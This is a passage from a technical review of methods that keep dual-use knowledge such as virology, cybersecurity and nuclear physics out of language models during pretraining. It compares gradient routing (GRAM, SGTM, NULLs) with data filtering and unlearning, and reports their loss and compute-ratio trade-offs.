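The SGTM results are only indirect evidence about hazardous knowledge, because most of Wikipedia's biology articles wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Two other routing experiments used text closer to the subjects that worry developers. Cloud and colleagues ran one on virology in 2024, and Roland and colleagues published one in July 2026 that used GRAM on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics.

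### Routing 20 words

Cloud and colleagues used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and a very simple labelling method. They chose 20 tokens, including "virus", "influenza", "herpes", "pathogens" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 hidden units in each of the model's first eight blocks, whatever the surrounding text was about. After training, they deleted those units.

The deletion alone raised loss on general web text by 1.939, more than it raised loss on hazardous biology. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text. To test whether the hazardous knowledge would return quickly, they then trained it for 20 steps on two examples of hazardous-biology text and recorded the lowest loss it reached. The hazardous text came from a collection that accompanies the WMDP-Bio test.

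| Test text | Loss before deletion | Loss just after deletion | Loss after repair and relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| Hazardous biology, leaving out the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 (+0.032) |

The second row shows that the model became worse at predicting the words around terms like "herpes", which nobody had routed, as well as the terms themselves. This is encouraging for removal, because routing a short list of words can also put knowledge of the wider subject in the removable units.

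The result is less encouraging for benign knowledge because the 20 routed tokens also included "cell", "DNA", "gene" and "tumor", which are common in ordinary biology and medicine. The extra loss on unrouted words could come from hazardous virology, harmless genetics or both, and Cloud and colleagues didn't test the model on harmless biology.

The 0.032 rise in loss on general text isn't trivial either. It is an increase of about 1.1%, which corresponds to a compute penalty of about 20% using the earlier exponent of 0.05. A longer repair might have reduced the rise. The researchers didn't train a filtered model of this size, so the experiment doesn't show whether filtering would have done less damage.

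### How GRAM works

GRAM doesn't need a repair step, because the shared part of the model spends most of its training working without the removable parts. Roland and colleagues start with an ordinary transformer and add one small MLP, called a module, to every block for each dual-use subject. For an input x, the expanded MLP computes

output = core(x) + m₁ · module₁(x) + m₂ · module₂(x) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core MLP is always on. Everything else in the model, including the attention heads and the embeddings, is shared, whereas SGTM also reserved an attention head for the forget set.

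During GRAM's training, the label on the text determines which module runs. Afterwards, the developer switches modules on or off for each group of users. A mixture-of-experts model looks similar, but it uses a small network that learns to send each token to one of several MLPs.

When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the paper, and the shared parameters sometimes do. On general text, the shared parameters always learn, and now and then a randomly chosen module runs and learns too. The developer controls this with three settings:

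| Setting | What it controls | Effect of raising it | Value in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary spread | Chance that dual-use text also updates the shared parameters | Better performance on everything, including the removed subjects | 0.5 |
| Core robustness | Chance that a random module also runs on general text | General performance depends less on which modules are on, but the kept subjects get worse | 0.2 |
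| Auxiliary factor | How often training draws on each dual-use subject | More practice on dual-use text and less on general text | 4 for code, 3 for the others |

Auxiliary spread has the most direct effect on the trade-off between removal and collateral loss. In the children's story experiment, raising it from 0 (full isolation) to 1 increased the compute ratio from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories and from 0.88 to 1.04 on the topics to be kept. But it also weakened removal, increasing the ratio on the removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89.

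The core robustness setting matters mainly for developers who want to keep some modules. At 0, the story model's ratio on general stories was 0.98 with all the modules off but 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never run on general stories and interfered with them. In the middle of the range, both ratios were about 0.93. At 1, the ratio with all modules off fell to 0.79 because the core had never handled general text alone.

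So part of GRAM's collateral loss comes from preserving the ability to switch subjects back on. A developer who only wanted to delete them could set core robustness to 0 and get a general ratio of 0.98, at least as good as filtering's 0.96. At this setting, the average ratio on the removed topics was 0.77, about the same as filtering's 0.78.

Anthropic describes GRAM in its simplest form, with the shared parameters frozen whenever the model trains on dual-use text. In the main test, they were frozen only half the time. Training also used each virology paper about three times, so the shared parameters were updated on it about 1.5 times on average, compared with once in the ordinary model. Deleting the module still removed a surprising amount of virology knowledge, probably because the module was also active during training and had already learned much of what was needed to predict virology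 text, an effect called absorption.

### The story test

The first test of GRAM used a 26-million-parameter model and two million computer-written children's stories sorted into 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. The table shows the compute ratios from Roland and colleagues' project page for those four topics when the model was supposed to lack all of them.

| Removed topic | Filtering | GRAM |
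|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Alien encounters | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Bygone eras | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRAM closely matched the effect of filtering on every topic, but that effect varied greatly between topics. A model trained without stories about a bygone era could predict such stories as well as an ordinary model 90% of the way through training, presumably because it had learned nearly everything it needed from the other stories. Removing the labelled text does little in such cases, whichever method the developer uses.

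One story prompt shows what successful removal looks like. In it, a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring sound before dawn. The ordinary model continued the story with a spaceship landing in his backyard, while GRAM, with the alien module off, wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

The size of the forget set also affected general performance. In separate runs, Roland and colleagues kept the removable topics at 20% of the training text and increased their number from four to 20. The ratio on general stories stayed at about 0.88, compared with 0.94 in the main story test, where the four topics made up a much smaller share of the text. The number of modules therefore seems to matter less than how much general text they displace.

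### Four dual-use subjects

The main test used models with 800 million parameters. Their general training data was 13.4 billion tokens of educational web pages, 2.4 billion tokens of computer code and 160 million tokens of papers from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers. The four dual-use subjects had about 40 million tokens each, or 0.25% of the total:

- virology papers from Europe PMC, a collection of biomedical literature
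- arXiv papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems
- nuclear physics papers from arXiv and the US Department of Energy
- code in Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for a company's private code

The researchers included general arXiv papers so that they wouldn't mistake a model's familiarity with the style of scientific papers for knowledge of nuclear physics.

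The tests covered five capability profiles, each specifying which subjects a version of the model should cover. One profile included only general knowledge, and each of the other four added one dual-use subject.

The researchers compared GRAM with filtering, LoRA and MaxEnt. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds small sets of parameters called adapters to a finished model and trains only those. Here the researchers trained the original model only on general text, then trained each adapter on one dual-use subject. Removing an adapter leaves a model that was never trained on that subject, so this use of LoRA is a form of filtering with the knowledge added back for some users. MaxEnt is the unlearning method from the earlier discussion of relearning.

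The next table gives the average compute ratios over the five profiles. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals from three training runs.

| Method | General text | Dual-use subjects kept | Dual-use subjects removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.992 ± 0.047 | 0.824 ± 0.085 | 0.530 ± 0.009 |
| GRAM | 0.959 ± 0.042 | 0.965 ± 0.024 | 0.543 ± 0.007 |
| LoRA | 0.947 ± 0.052 | 0.979 ± 0.026 | 0.514 ± 0.009 |
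| MaxEnt | 0.887 ± 0.168 | 1.006 ± 0.063 | 0.459 ± 0.145 |

GRAM and filtering removed almost the same amount, so their results on general text can be compared almost directly. GRAM was three points worse, which is well within the margin of error.

Even if the gap is real, deleting modules may have caused little of it. Training drew on the dual-use text three or four times as often, which displaced about 2% of the general text. The researchers also shortened GRAM's training, probably by about another 1%, to make up for the extra parameters. Together, these two changes could explain the whole gap. Roland and colleagues also gradually turned single modules up from off to fully on, and performance on general text stayed flat.

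GRAM seems to do much better than filtering on the dual-use subjects that a profile keeps, with a ratio of 0.965 against 0.824. If this held up, a vaccine laboratory should prefer a GRAM model with the virology module on to a model filtered of every dual-use subject except virology.

But the comparison is unfair to filtering. GRAM trained on the dual-use text more often, and the ordinary model was trained differently from most of the others. Each training step combines several small batches of text, and for most models the researchers used a simpler way of combining them, which turned out to be bad for learning rare subjects. When they trained an ordinary 200-million-parameter model the simpler way, its ratio on the dual-use subjects fell from 1.00 to 0.76, even though nothing had been removed. Filtering's low score at 800 million parameters may therefore have little to do with filtering.

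Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM also benefits from learning from all four subjects, because knowledge of one may help with another. That may be part of the explanation, but LoRA did just as well on the kept subjects even though each of its adapters learned only one subject.

The better way of combining batches also raised GRAM's ratio on general text from 0.94 to 0.99 at 200 million parameters, while the ratio on the removed subjects barely changed. The researchers ran this comparison only once, but it suggests that GRAM's small loss on general text is at least partly avoidable.

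An earlier conference abstract by Roland and colleagues, which used a different name for GRAM, stated that the method preserved capabilities better than LoRA. The averages over the five profiles don't show this advantage, since LoRA removed slightly more than GRAM and the two did about equally well on everything else. But GRAM did preserve more when all four modules or adapters were on together, with ratios of 0.902 on general text and 0.948 on virology, compared with 0.761 and 0.780 for LoRA.

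At the same level of removal, LoRA and GRAM performed about equally well on general stories. In the main story test, LoRA's ratio on general stories was 0.84 against GRAM's 0.94, but LoRA had also removed more. With auxiliary spread at 0, GRAM's ratio on the removed topics matched LoRA's at 0.69, and its ratio on general stories fell to 0.90. LoRA could also reach 0.90 on general stories if it used more of its compute on general text, and its ratio on the removed topics then stayed between 0.69 and 0.74.

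MaxEnt had the lowest average on the removed subjects, but its results varied so much between runs that the ranking is uncertain. It also had the lowest score on general text, and a little fine-tuning undid most of the removal.

### How much was removed from each subject?

Per-subject figures are available for the profile that keeps virology. In that profile, the average ratio on the three removed subjects was 0.491 for filtering and 0.494 for GRAM.

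| Subject | GRAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.960 | 0.948 |
| Virology (kept) | 0.985 | 0.951 |
| Cybersecurity (removed) | 0.760 | 0.723 |
| Nuclear physics (removed) | 0.650 | 0.601 |
| Lisp (removed) | 0.070 | 0.103 |

Roland and colleagues don't report the ratio for virology when it is removed, but we can estimate it. The overall average of 0.543 weights the four subjects equally, so their ratios should add up to about 2.17. Subtracting the other three leaves about 0.69 for virology. The same calculation gives about 0.65 for filtering and 0.63 for LoRA. These estimates assume that the ratio for a removed subject doesn't depend on which other subject the model keeps. In the story test, the ratio varied by only a few points.

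The overall average therefore makes the removal of hazardous knowledge look more thorough than it was. GRAM averaged about 0.70 on the three subjects that could be dangerous, and including Lisp lowers the average to 0.54. With its cybersecurity module off, GRAM could predict security papers as well as an ordinary model does about three-quarters of the way through training. With the same exponent of 0.05, that corresponds to a rise in loss of about 1.4%, compared with 14% for Lisp.

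The likely reason is that the general text contains a lot about viruses, computer security and nuclear physics. The researchers removed Lisp from the general code, but they didn't filter dual-use subjects out of the web pages. Those pages came from FineWeb-Edu. Rathi and Radford's classifier flagged 18% of the documents in that collection as medical, a category that included virology. A model without the virology papers can still learn about viruses from thousands of ordinary web pages.

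This experimental setup is reasonable if the dangerous details appear mainly in research papers. But it means that the small loss on general text comes from giving up 160 million tokens of specialist text, and removing most of what a model knows about virology could cause a much larger loss. If the two measures were equivalent, SGTM's 99% compute penalty on biology would be a ratio of about 0.01. GRAM's result for virology is at the mild end of the trade-off curve, where low collateral loss is easiest to achieve.

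### Did neighbouring subjects suffer?

Anthropic writes in its summary of the work that removal "did not degrade general performance". The measurements support this for general text. They don't show how removal affected the subjects closest to the removed ones, because neither the paper nor its appendices include scores for immunology, bacteriology, defensive security or nuclear medicine.

The score on general text couldn't have revealed such damage. Its margin of error of 0.042 corresponds to a change in loss of about 0.2%. If closely related subjects make up 1% of the general test text, the loss on them could rise by about 20% before the average moved by 0.2%. That would be more than the rise for Lisp, which the model had almost entirely failed to learn. Even if related subjects made up 10% of the text, a 2% rise in their loss, equivalent to a compute penalty of about a third, could go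 unnoticed.

The training text also lacked an obvious set of harmless biomedical papers to score. The virology papers came from Europe PMC, but the general papers came from arXiv, which mostly covers physics, mathematics and computer science. The general data included no Europe PMC papers on immunology or bacteriology.

The forget set also contained much of the harmless knowledge. Roland and colleagues labelled whole datasets, so papers on vaccine design and papers on making a virus spread more easily both counted as virology. The cybersecurity data included operating systems and networking, and papers on cryptography are often about defending systems. The forget score improves when a model gets worse at predicting any of these papers, even though hospitals and company security teams using the public version lose some useful knowledge as a result.

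The paper's own examples show how harmless the removed text can be. The researchers tested which words became harder to predict in one sentence from each of the three hazardous subjects. The virology sentence described how herpes virus stays dormant in the body. With the virology module off, the loss rose mostly on specialist words such as "latency", "expression" and "viral", and hardly at all on ordinary words. "Expression" is a basic term throughout genetics, so the model might also have become worse at predicting it in a genetics paper. The examples can't confirm this, because the researchers chose the sentences to illustrate the effect and took all of them from the removed subjects.

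The Wikipedia experiment gives some reason to worry. SGTM's penalty there was only 5% on general knowledge, similar to GRAM's 4% here, but it was 38% on adjacent subjects.

GRAM probably loses less knowledge of adjacent subjects than SGTM, for two reasons. First, SGTM's removable part learned from nearly nine-tenths of all the text, so it could absorb a lot of harmless medicine and chemistry, while any one GRAM module ran on only about 5% of the general text under the main test's settings. Second, GRAM's shared parameters also learned from half of the dual-use text, so some of what the model learned about the immune system from virology papers should remain after the module is removed. Both reasons are speculative because the loss has not been measured.

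Roland and colleagues acknowledge in their forum post that general biology and virology might be too closely related for any method to separate them cleanly. Filtering would then fail, because removing the dangerous knowledge would also remove too much useful knowledge, and GRAM would fail too. Cloud and colleagues described the same dilemma in 2024. A narrow filter might leave enough general biology for a model to work out the dangerous parts, while a broad one might make the model useless for biology. They hoped that routing could isolate a narrower set of abilities than filtering can, but GRAM doesn't test this because its labels cover whole fields.

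All of GRAM's results are also measurements of loss. The researchers didn't train the models to follow instructions or ask them any questions about virology or security, so it is unclear how much of the difference a user would notice.

The missing measurement should be fairly easy to make. The GRAM and filtered models already exist, and Europe PMC has plenty of papers on immunology and bacteriology. Scoring those papers with the virology module on and off would show how much adjacent knowledge the deletion removes, and scoring them with the filtered models would show whether filtering removes less.

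## Why does neighbouring knowledge suffer at all?

Suppose someone ran that test and found that GRAM predicts immunology papers worse with its virology module off. The cause could be mislabelling, if some immunology papers were labelled as virology in training. It could also be transfer, if the virology papers taught the model some immunology. Or routing may have interfered with training, either by slowing the learning of immunology or by putting it in a part of the network that the developer later deletes. The remedy depends on the cause, and some methods are more prone to one cause than to another.

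| Cause | Document filtering | Token masking or removal | Routing, then ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text wrongly flagged | The model loses the whole document | The model loses practice at predicting the flagged words | Ablation deletes most of what the text taught |
| Transfer from the forget set | Lost entirely | Partly kept, because the model still learns from the unflagged text nearby | Kept only if the text also updates the shared parameters |
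| Interference with training | None | Small, because masked positions take up room in each batch | Can be large |

### Harmless text with the wrong label

Classifiers are more likely to flag harmless text by mistake when it resembles the text they target. A medical classifier is much more likely to flag an article on cell biology than one on medieval history, because cell biology shares so much vocabulary with medicine. Even a modest overall error rate can therefore do a lot of damage to adjacent knowledge.

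Glarou and Jaggi's document filter, which had a precision of only 45%, may be an example. It was supposed to remove medical knowledge and spare biology. In their 113-million-parameter models, however, it raised the loss on abstracts from bioRxiv, an archive of biology papers, 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as the loss on medical papers. On test questions, biology loss rose only about a third as much as medical loss. The choice of texts may explain part of the difference, since abstracts are full of technical terms and the medical papers probably contain more ordinary prose.

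Mistakes do even more harm when the developer trains the model against the flagged text, as Glarou and Jaggi do in their method. The model then gets worse at predicting a wrongly flagged harmless document, rather than merely not learning from it. They therefore used a much stricter standard for this text, which had a precision of 94% but caught only 51% of the medical documents.

A label can also be correct but too coarse. Papers on vaccine design belong to virology, so even a perfect virology classifier would flag them. Finer labels help. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering gave a lower biology loss than document filtering at the same medical loss. But they also note that their labels show what a token is about, which is only a proxy for what a model learns from it. Some text makes a model better at medicine without containing any medical knowledge.

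### When the forget set teaches its neighbours

An article about how a virus enters a cell also teaches the model about cell membranes. If the developer removes the article, the model loses that lesson even though the article was correctly labelled as dual-use.

The clearest sign of this is the weak Wikipedia filter's 7% penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment, even though it removed none of these subjects. Shilov and colleagues regard this loss as inherent in removing biology, and expect it to be larger with a perfect filter. Such a filter would also remove biology paragraphs inside medical articles, which are missed when each article gets a single label. Better labels could therefore increase the loss of adjacent knowledge in some cases.

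The amount of transfer varies a lot between subjects. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, where the labels came from a database, removing every viral protein barely changed the loss on other proteins. Encyclopedia articles on biology and medicine overlap much more, because they explain the same cells and diseases.

A test by Roland and colleagues with 400-million-parameter models seems to show strong transfer. Filtering with perfect labels had a compute ratio of 0.92 on general text, compared with 0.99 when half the labels were missing and the unlabelled dual-use text stayed in. They suggest that the extra dual-use text helped the model learn general text. But this text made up only about 0.5% of the training data, so it is hard to believe that it had as much effect as 7% of the compute. Filtering with complete labels also had a ratio of 0.99 in their main test. Chance or some difference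 in the training set-up seems more likely to explain most of the gap.

### When training gets in the way

SGTM and the weak filter used the same labels, and in both cases the biology articles never updated the parameters that remained in the finished model. Wrong labels and lost transfer should therefore have done about as much damage under both methods, but the penalty on adjacent knowledge was 38% for SGTM and 7% for the filter.

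The other 31 points must come mostly from the training steps that SGTM spends on biology and from the medicine and chemistry that ablation deletes. Those training steps probably also explain much of SGTM's 5% penalty on general knowledge. Some of this loss is intended, because some of what the removable part absorbs from a medical article is biology that the developer wanted to remove.

Small details of training can have a very large effect. Glarou and Jaggi's method alternates between ordinary training and occasional steps that make the model worse at medical text. The researchers tested two versions, one that keeps separate running averages of past gradients for each kind of step and one that shares a single set, using both the AdamW and Muon training algorithms. The table shows the change in loss for their 113-million-parameter models, compared with an unfiltered model.

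| Training algorithm | Running averages | General text | Biology | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Separate | −0.02 | +0.57 | +0.47 |
| Muon | Shared | −0.01 | +25.60 | +10.99 |
| AdamW | Separate | +0.07 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| AdamW | Shared | +0.05 | +14.13 | +13.83 |

The data and labels were the same in each pair of runs, so the severe damage to biology came entirely from the shared averages. With sharing, gradients from the medical steps kept influencing ordinary training, and vice versa. The loss on general text hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that loss would have missed the problem.

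A rise of 25.60 in loss is well beyond what random guessing would produce, so the model must have been assigning extremely low probabilities to the right words, and the figure doesn't measure how much knowledge it lost. Nearly all the extra medical loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, which suggests that most of that knowledge was still there. The extra biology loss may have been equally superficial, but the paper doesn't report whether it recovered.

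GRAM's simpler way of combining batches caused a milder problem of this kind. It filled each training step with one type of text, such as only virology or only general text. The better way mixes the types within each step and keeps the modules' gradients separate. This change improved the model on general text without weakening removal, so developers can fix at least some interference.

### Does it matter how a model organises its knowledge?

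Two subjects are entangled in a model if they share internal structure, such as features or parameters. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, have long suspected that entanglement makes it harder to remove one subject without damaging the other. But earlier experiments varied the data or the unlearning method, which could have changed the results for reasons other than entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues kept both fixed and varied the model.

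The experiment used six 254-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. One never used SGTM, and the others used it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. Ordinary training came first because even occasional SGTM steps spread throughout the run would have separated biology from other subjects through absorption. The removable part stayed in the models after training, since SGTM was used only to reduce entanglement.

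To check that this had worked, they recorded the final layer's activity on 1,024 test texts for each pair of subjects. They averaged the activity over each text and scaled it to a standard length, which turned every text into a point in space. They then compared the two clouds of points in three ways:

- The variance entanglement score compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between the clouds.
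- Maximum mean discrepancy compares the clouds' average positions after a transformation that makes differences in shape count too.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other, averaged over 512 random directions.

On all three measures, biology moved away from the other subjects as the share of SGTM steps grew, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%. It moved only about two-thirds as far from medicine, chemistry and environment as from the remaining subjects. These adjacent subjects also drifted slightly away from the remaining ones, although SGTM had treated both groups alike. The researchers suspect absorption, because articles on adjacent subjects contain unlabelled biology.

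They then unlearned biology from every model with three methods. Weighted Gradient Ascent (WGA) trains on the retain set while raising the loss on biology, especially on the words the model predicts most confidently. Weight Divergence Regularization (WDR) also trains on the retain set but adds a reward for moving the parameters away from their original values. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activity in random directions on biology text and holds it steady on the retain set. None of the methods trained on the adjacent subjects, so nothing protected them directly.

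The table compares the model trained without SGTM to the most disentangled models, at the point where biology loss had risen by 0.4.

| Unlearning method | Damage to the retain set in the most entangled model | Damage to adjacent subjects in the most entangled model |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as high | About 4 times as high |
| WDR | About 1.3 times as high, within the margin of error | Slightly higher, within the margin of error |
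| RMU | About 4 times as high, but tiny in every model | No clear order |

The WGA result is the most convincing. Changing only how the model had been trained removed about three-quarters of the damage to adjacent knowledge. With RMU, the retain loss rose about a hundredth as much as it did with WDR, and the model with 20% SGTM steps did about as well as the most disentangled ones. Wybitul and colleagues think RMU's effect on adjacent subjects was too small to rank the models. That seems reasonable, but it means only one method gave a clear result for adjacent knowledge.

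SGTM may have changed more than entanglement. It was designed to concentrate biology in a small group of parameters, so unlearning may have done less damage because of where the biology was stored. The models also knew different amounts of biology before unlearning. According to Shilov and colleagues, a model trained entirely with SGTM has an 85% compute penalty on biology even before ablation. Raising its biology loss by 0.4 may therefore remove a different amount of knowledge than the same rise would in an ordinary model.

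The comparison measures damage from each model's own starting point, so it also leaves out any performance lost to SGTM during pretraining. A developer who trained a disentangled model to unlearn biology from it later would incur that loss as well. Still, the study is good evidence that some collateral loss depends on how a model stores its knowledge. This matters most for unlearning and routing, which both remove knowledge from a network that has already learned it.

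### What should removal leave behind?

A model can often answer questions about an article it was never trained on. Wikipedia's article on a small French town may be the only source for the name of the town's first mayor, but a model trained on other text about France can still guess which language the residents speak. Ideally, removing the article would delete the mayor's name without affecting the model's ability to guess the language.

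Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) test this directly in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. Their method, NULLs, gives each source of training text its own small set of hidden units. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of about six million articles as a separate source. Every MLP has 500 always-on shared units and a pool of 8,000 others called sinks. Each article's title determines a fixed random set of 100 sinks, so two articles have about one sink in common on average.

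All articles update the shared units, and nobody labels which facts are unique to one article. Competition between updates separates these facts from the ones that many articles repeat. If a fact appears in only one article, updates from millions of other articles keep disturbing what the shared units learn about it. The article's own sinks are disturbed much less, so they learn the fact first, leaving little for the shared units to learn. Facts that many articles repeat build up in the shared units. Removing an article means switching off its sinks and using those of the most similar article instead.

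They tested the model with fill-in-the-blank questions and scored each fact by its truth ratio:

truth ratio = P(correct answer)^(1/n) / average of P(wrong answer)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in each answer, so long answers aren't at a disadvantage. A ratio above 1 counts as knowing the fact. The researchers also trained a model without the articles in question and used it to sort the facts into three groups:

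| Kind of fact | Definition | After NULLs removes the article |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | Appears in one article, and the retrained model gets it wrong | Mostly gone |
| Inferred | Appears in one article, but the retrained model still gets it right | Kept |
| Shared | Appears in several articles | Kept |

NULLs closely matched the retrained model on all three kinds. The result is especially good for the inferred facts, because the researchers chose ones the retrained model got right, so chance should have favoured that model. But some of these facts may have come from the similar article's sinks rather than from general understanding. Two ordinary unlearning methods did much worse, damaging facts in related articles about as quickly as they removed those in the target article.

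The isolation also had very little effect on general ability. NULLs averaged 56.0% on four standard tests, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size, a difference within the margin of error. Unlike SGTM, NULLs never blocks updates to the shared units.

But removing one article in six million is much easier than removing a dangerous subject. If each paper were its own source, a hazardous fact that appears in 50 virology papers would count as shared, and NULLs would keep it. To remove it, the developer would have to define all of virology as one source before training. Ghosal and colleagues tried something similar with the seven Harry Potter books, and switching off the books' sinks produced a model that matched one never trained on them. They didn't test the model's knowledge of related works, such as other fantasy novels.

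A model may also be able to work out a dangerous fact from harmless text, which limits how much any of these methods can remove.

### What could better labels or better training recover?

Better labels could save harmless text that a classifier flags by mistake or because the label covers a whole document or field. Such text probably accounts for most of the loss from a strict document filter. But better labels would also flag more hazardous passages, and losing those would offset part of the gain, since some of them teach the model about neighbouring subjects.

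Better training could reduce the extra loss that routing causes compared with filtering on the same labels. On Wikipedia, that extra loss accounted for up to 31 points of the adjacent penalty, though some of it was biology that SGTM correctly removed. Separate running averages, mixed training steps and less entangled models all seem promising. The first two require only changes to the training code.

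Some knowledge of harmless subjects is lost because the model would learn it only from the forget set. A developer can keep some of it by letting that text update the shared parameters, as GRAM does part of the time, but this also lets in hazardous knowledge. The loss might be around 7% of compute for subjects as close as biology and medicine, and near zero for others. Adding more harmless text about the neighbouring subject could make up for some of the loss, if the developer has more.

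## How do labelling errors and model size change the comparison?

A real classifier misses part of the forget set, and a model can learn a lot from a fraction of the text on a subject. Roland and colleagues hid the labels of half the training text from a filter, so it could drop only half of the documents on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. The resulting 400-million-parameter model still had a compute ratio of 0.85 on those subjects. To get much below that, a filter has to catch nearly all of the hazardous text. The usual way to catch more is to lower the classifier's threshold, but this also removes more harmless text, since the last hazardous documents caught tend to be the ones that look most like it. Missed documents therefore increase the loss of harmless knowledge indirectly, when a developer lowers the threshold to catch them.

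Routing could avoid this problem if the removable part of the network learned most of the knowledge in dual-use text that the labelling missed. The developer could then keep the labelling threshold high, which would miss some dual-use text but flag less of the harmless text by mistake.

### How absorption works

Absorption means that the removable parameters learn much of the knowledge in unlabelled forget text, even though the training code doesn't route that text to them. Suppose the removable part has learned some Spanish from labelled stories, and the model is then trained on a Spanish story without a label. All the parameters contribute to the prediction, and training can change any of them.

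With cross-entropy loss, the learning signal for the correct word has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. If the general parameters alone give it a probability of 0.1, the signal is 0.9. If the removable part raises the probability to 0.8, the signal falls to 0.2, so the general parameters learn much less from that word. A filtered model has no removable part, so it learns from the full signal whenever a Spanish story gets past the filter.

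Shilov and colleagues looked for direct evidence of absorption in a bilingual model that they had trained with SGTM and complete labels. They gave it new English and Spanish stories with all masking switched off, and calculated how strongly each story would change each group of parameters:

relative gradient norm = size of the gradient / size of the parameters

Dividing the updates by the size of the parameters makes the small removable group comparable with the much larger general one. Spanish stories mostly updated the removable parameters, and English stories mostly updated the general ones. Spanish stories also updated the removable parameters much more strongly than English stories did.

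The general parameters fit the explanation less well. The updates they received from English were only slightly larger than those from Spanish. If size were all that mattered, they should have learned a fair amount of Spanish from unlabelled stories, but in other runs they learned very little. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the updates' direction matters too, but they did not measure it. The model in this test was trained with complete labels, so the result doesn't show whether the removable part would specialise as well if many labels were missing from the start.

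### Removing Spanish with incomplete labels

Shilov and colleagues tested that directly in their bilingual experiment. They trained 64-million-parameter models on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each block for Spanish. They mixed a growing random share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled text, which also contained most of the English stories. Cloud and colleagues had used a similar design in 2024, labelling only a random share of the forget data and treating the rest as retain data.

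Filtering worked well with perfect labels, because the model then trained on no Spanish. But the filtered model's Spanish loss dropped quickly when the filter missed even a few stories. The SGTM model's loss fell much more slowly, and SGTM removed more Spanish knowledge than filtering at every error rate above zero. With 1% of the Spanish stories unlabelled, the SGTM model had almost the same Spanish loss as a perfectly filtered one.

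To measure how much the general parameters had learned from the missed stories, the researchers defined leakage:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run

They found the numerator of the leakage ratio by training ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the SGTM model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After ablation, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns from missed text in the ordinary way.

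If 144 million tokens were 20% of the Spanish text, there were about 720 million in all. SGTM needed labels for only 80% of them. To reach the same Spanish loss, a filter could miss only 965,000 tokens, which means a recall of 99.87%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Even at 2% leakage, a filter would need a recall of 99.2% to match SGTM with 40% of the labels missing.

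For a subject like virology, achieving such high recall would probably mean dropping a lot of harmless biology. But English and Spanish are much easier to tell apart than virology and immunology, so absorption may work better in this experiment than on a real dual-use subject. Shilov and colleagues also measured leakage without logit calibration, so the true leakage may be larger.

SGTM had a higher English loss than filtering did. When 1% of the Spanish was missed, SGTM finished training with about the same English loss as the filtered model had 80% of the way through its training. The filtered model used much less compute, because Spanish made up about 60% of the tokens by the same calculation and the researchers did not replace the text that the filter dropped. A developer could have used the saved compute to train on more English stories, if any were available.

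The researchers also varied both kinds of labelling error together. SGTM's disadvantage in English shrank as the classifier got worse. Its advantage in removing Spanish was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish stories.

Routing doesn't preserve the benign knowledge in harmless text that a classifier flags by mistake, so it can only save that knowledge if it is used with a higher threshold, which flags less harmless text. The experiment doesn't measure this saving because it compares SGTM and filtering at the same error rates. A fairer test would set a separate threshold for each method so that both models end up with the same Spanish loss, and then compare their English loss.

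### Half the labels missing

In their 400-million-parameter test, Roland and colleagues used real dual-use text and hid the labels of a random half of all the training text. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled half as general text. GRAM trained on that half with every module switched on and updated all the parameters. The table gives the compute ratios with all four dual-use subjects removed.

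| Method | General text | Dual-use subjects removed |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | Above 0.92 | 0.85 |

GRAM lost three points more than filtering on general text but removed far more dual-use knowledge. The filter could not be made stricter by lowering a threshold, because it had no information about the unlabelled half of the data. In this test, filtering could have matched GRAM's removal only by dropping all the unlabelled text, which contained the rest of the dual-use papers but also half of the general text.

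The missing labels may have weakened GRAM very little. With complete labels, its ratio on the removed subjects was about 0.70 at 200 million parameters and 0.54 at 800 million, so 0.60 is roughly the expected ratio at 400 million. This is only a rough check because the tests used different settings.

GRAM needed changes to work with missing labels. Roland and colleagues shrank each module from 10% of the normal MLP size to 1.25%, and the core MLP to 95%. They don't explain why this helped, but larger modules might have learned too much from the unlabelled general text, and ablation would then have deleted that knowledge. They attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption, but haven't tested this directly.

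### Random errors and systematic errors

In both experiments, labels were missing at random, so each unlabelled virology paper resembled many labelled ones. This is the best case for absorption. Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text. One might catch research papers on pathogens but miss forum posts that describe the same work in slang, or papers in a language that was rare in its training data. A virology module trained only on papers might absorb much less from those posts, leaving more of their content in the shared parameters.

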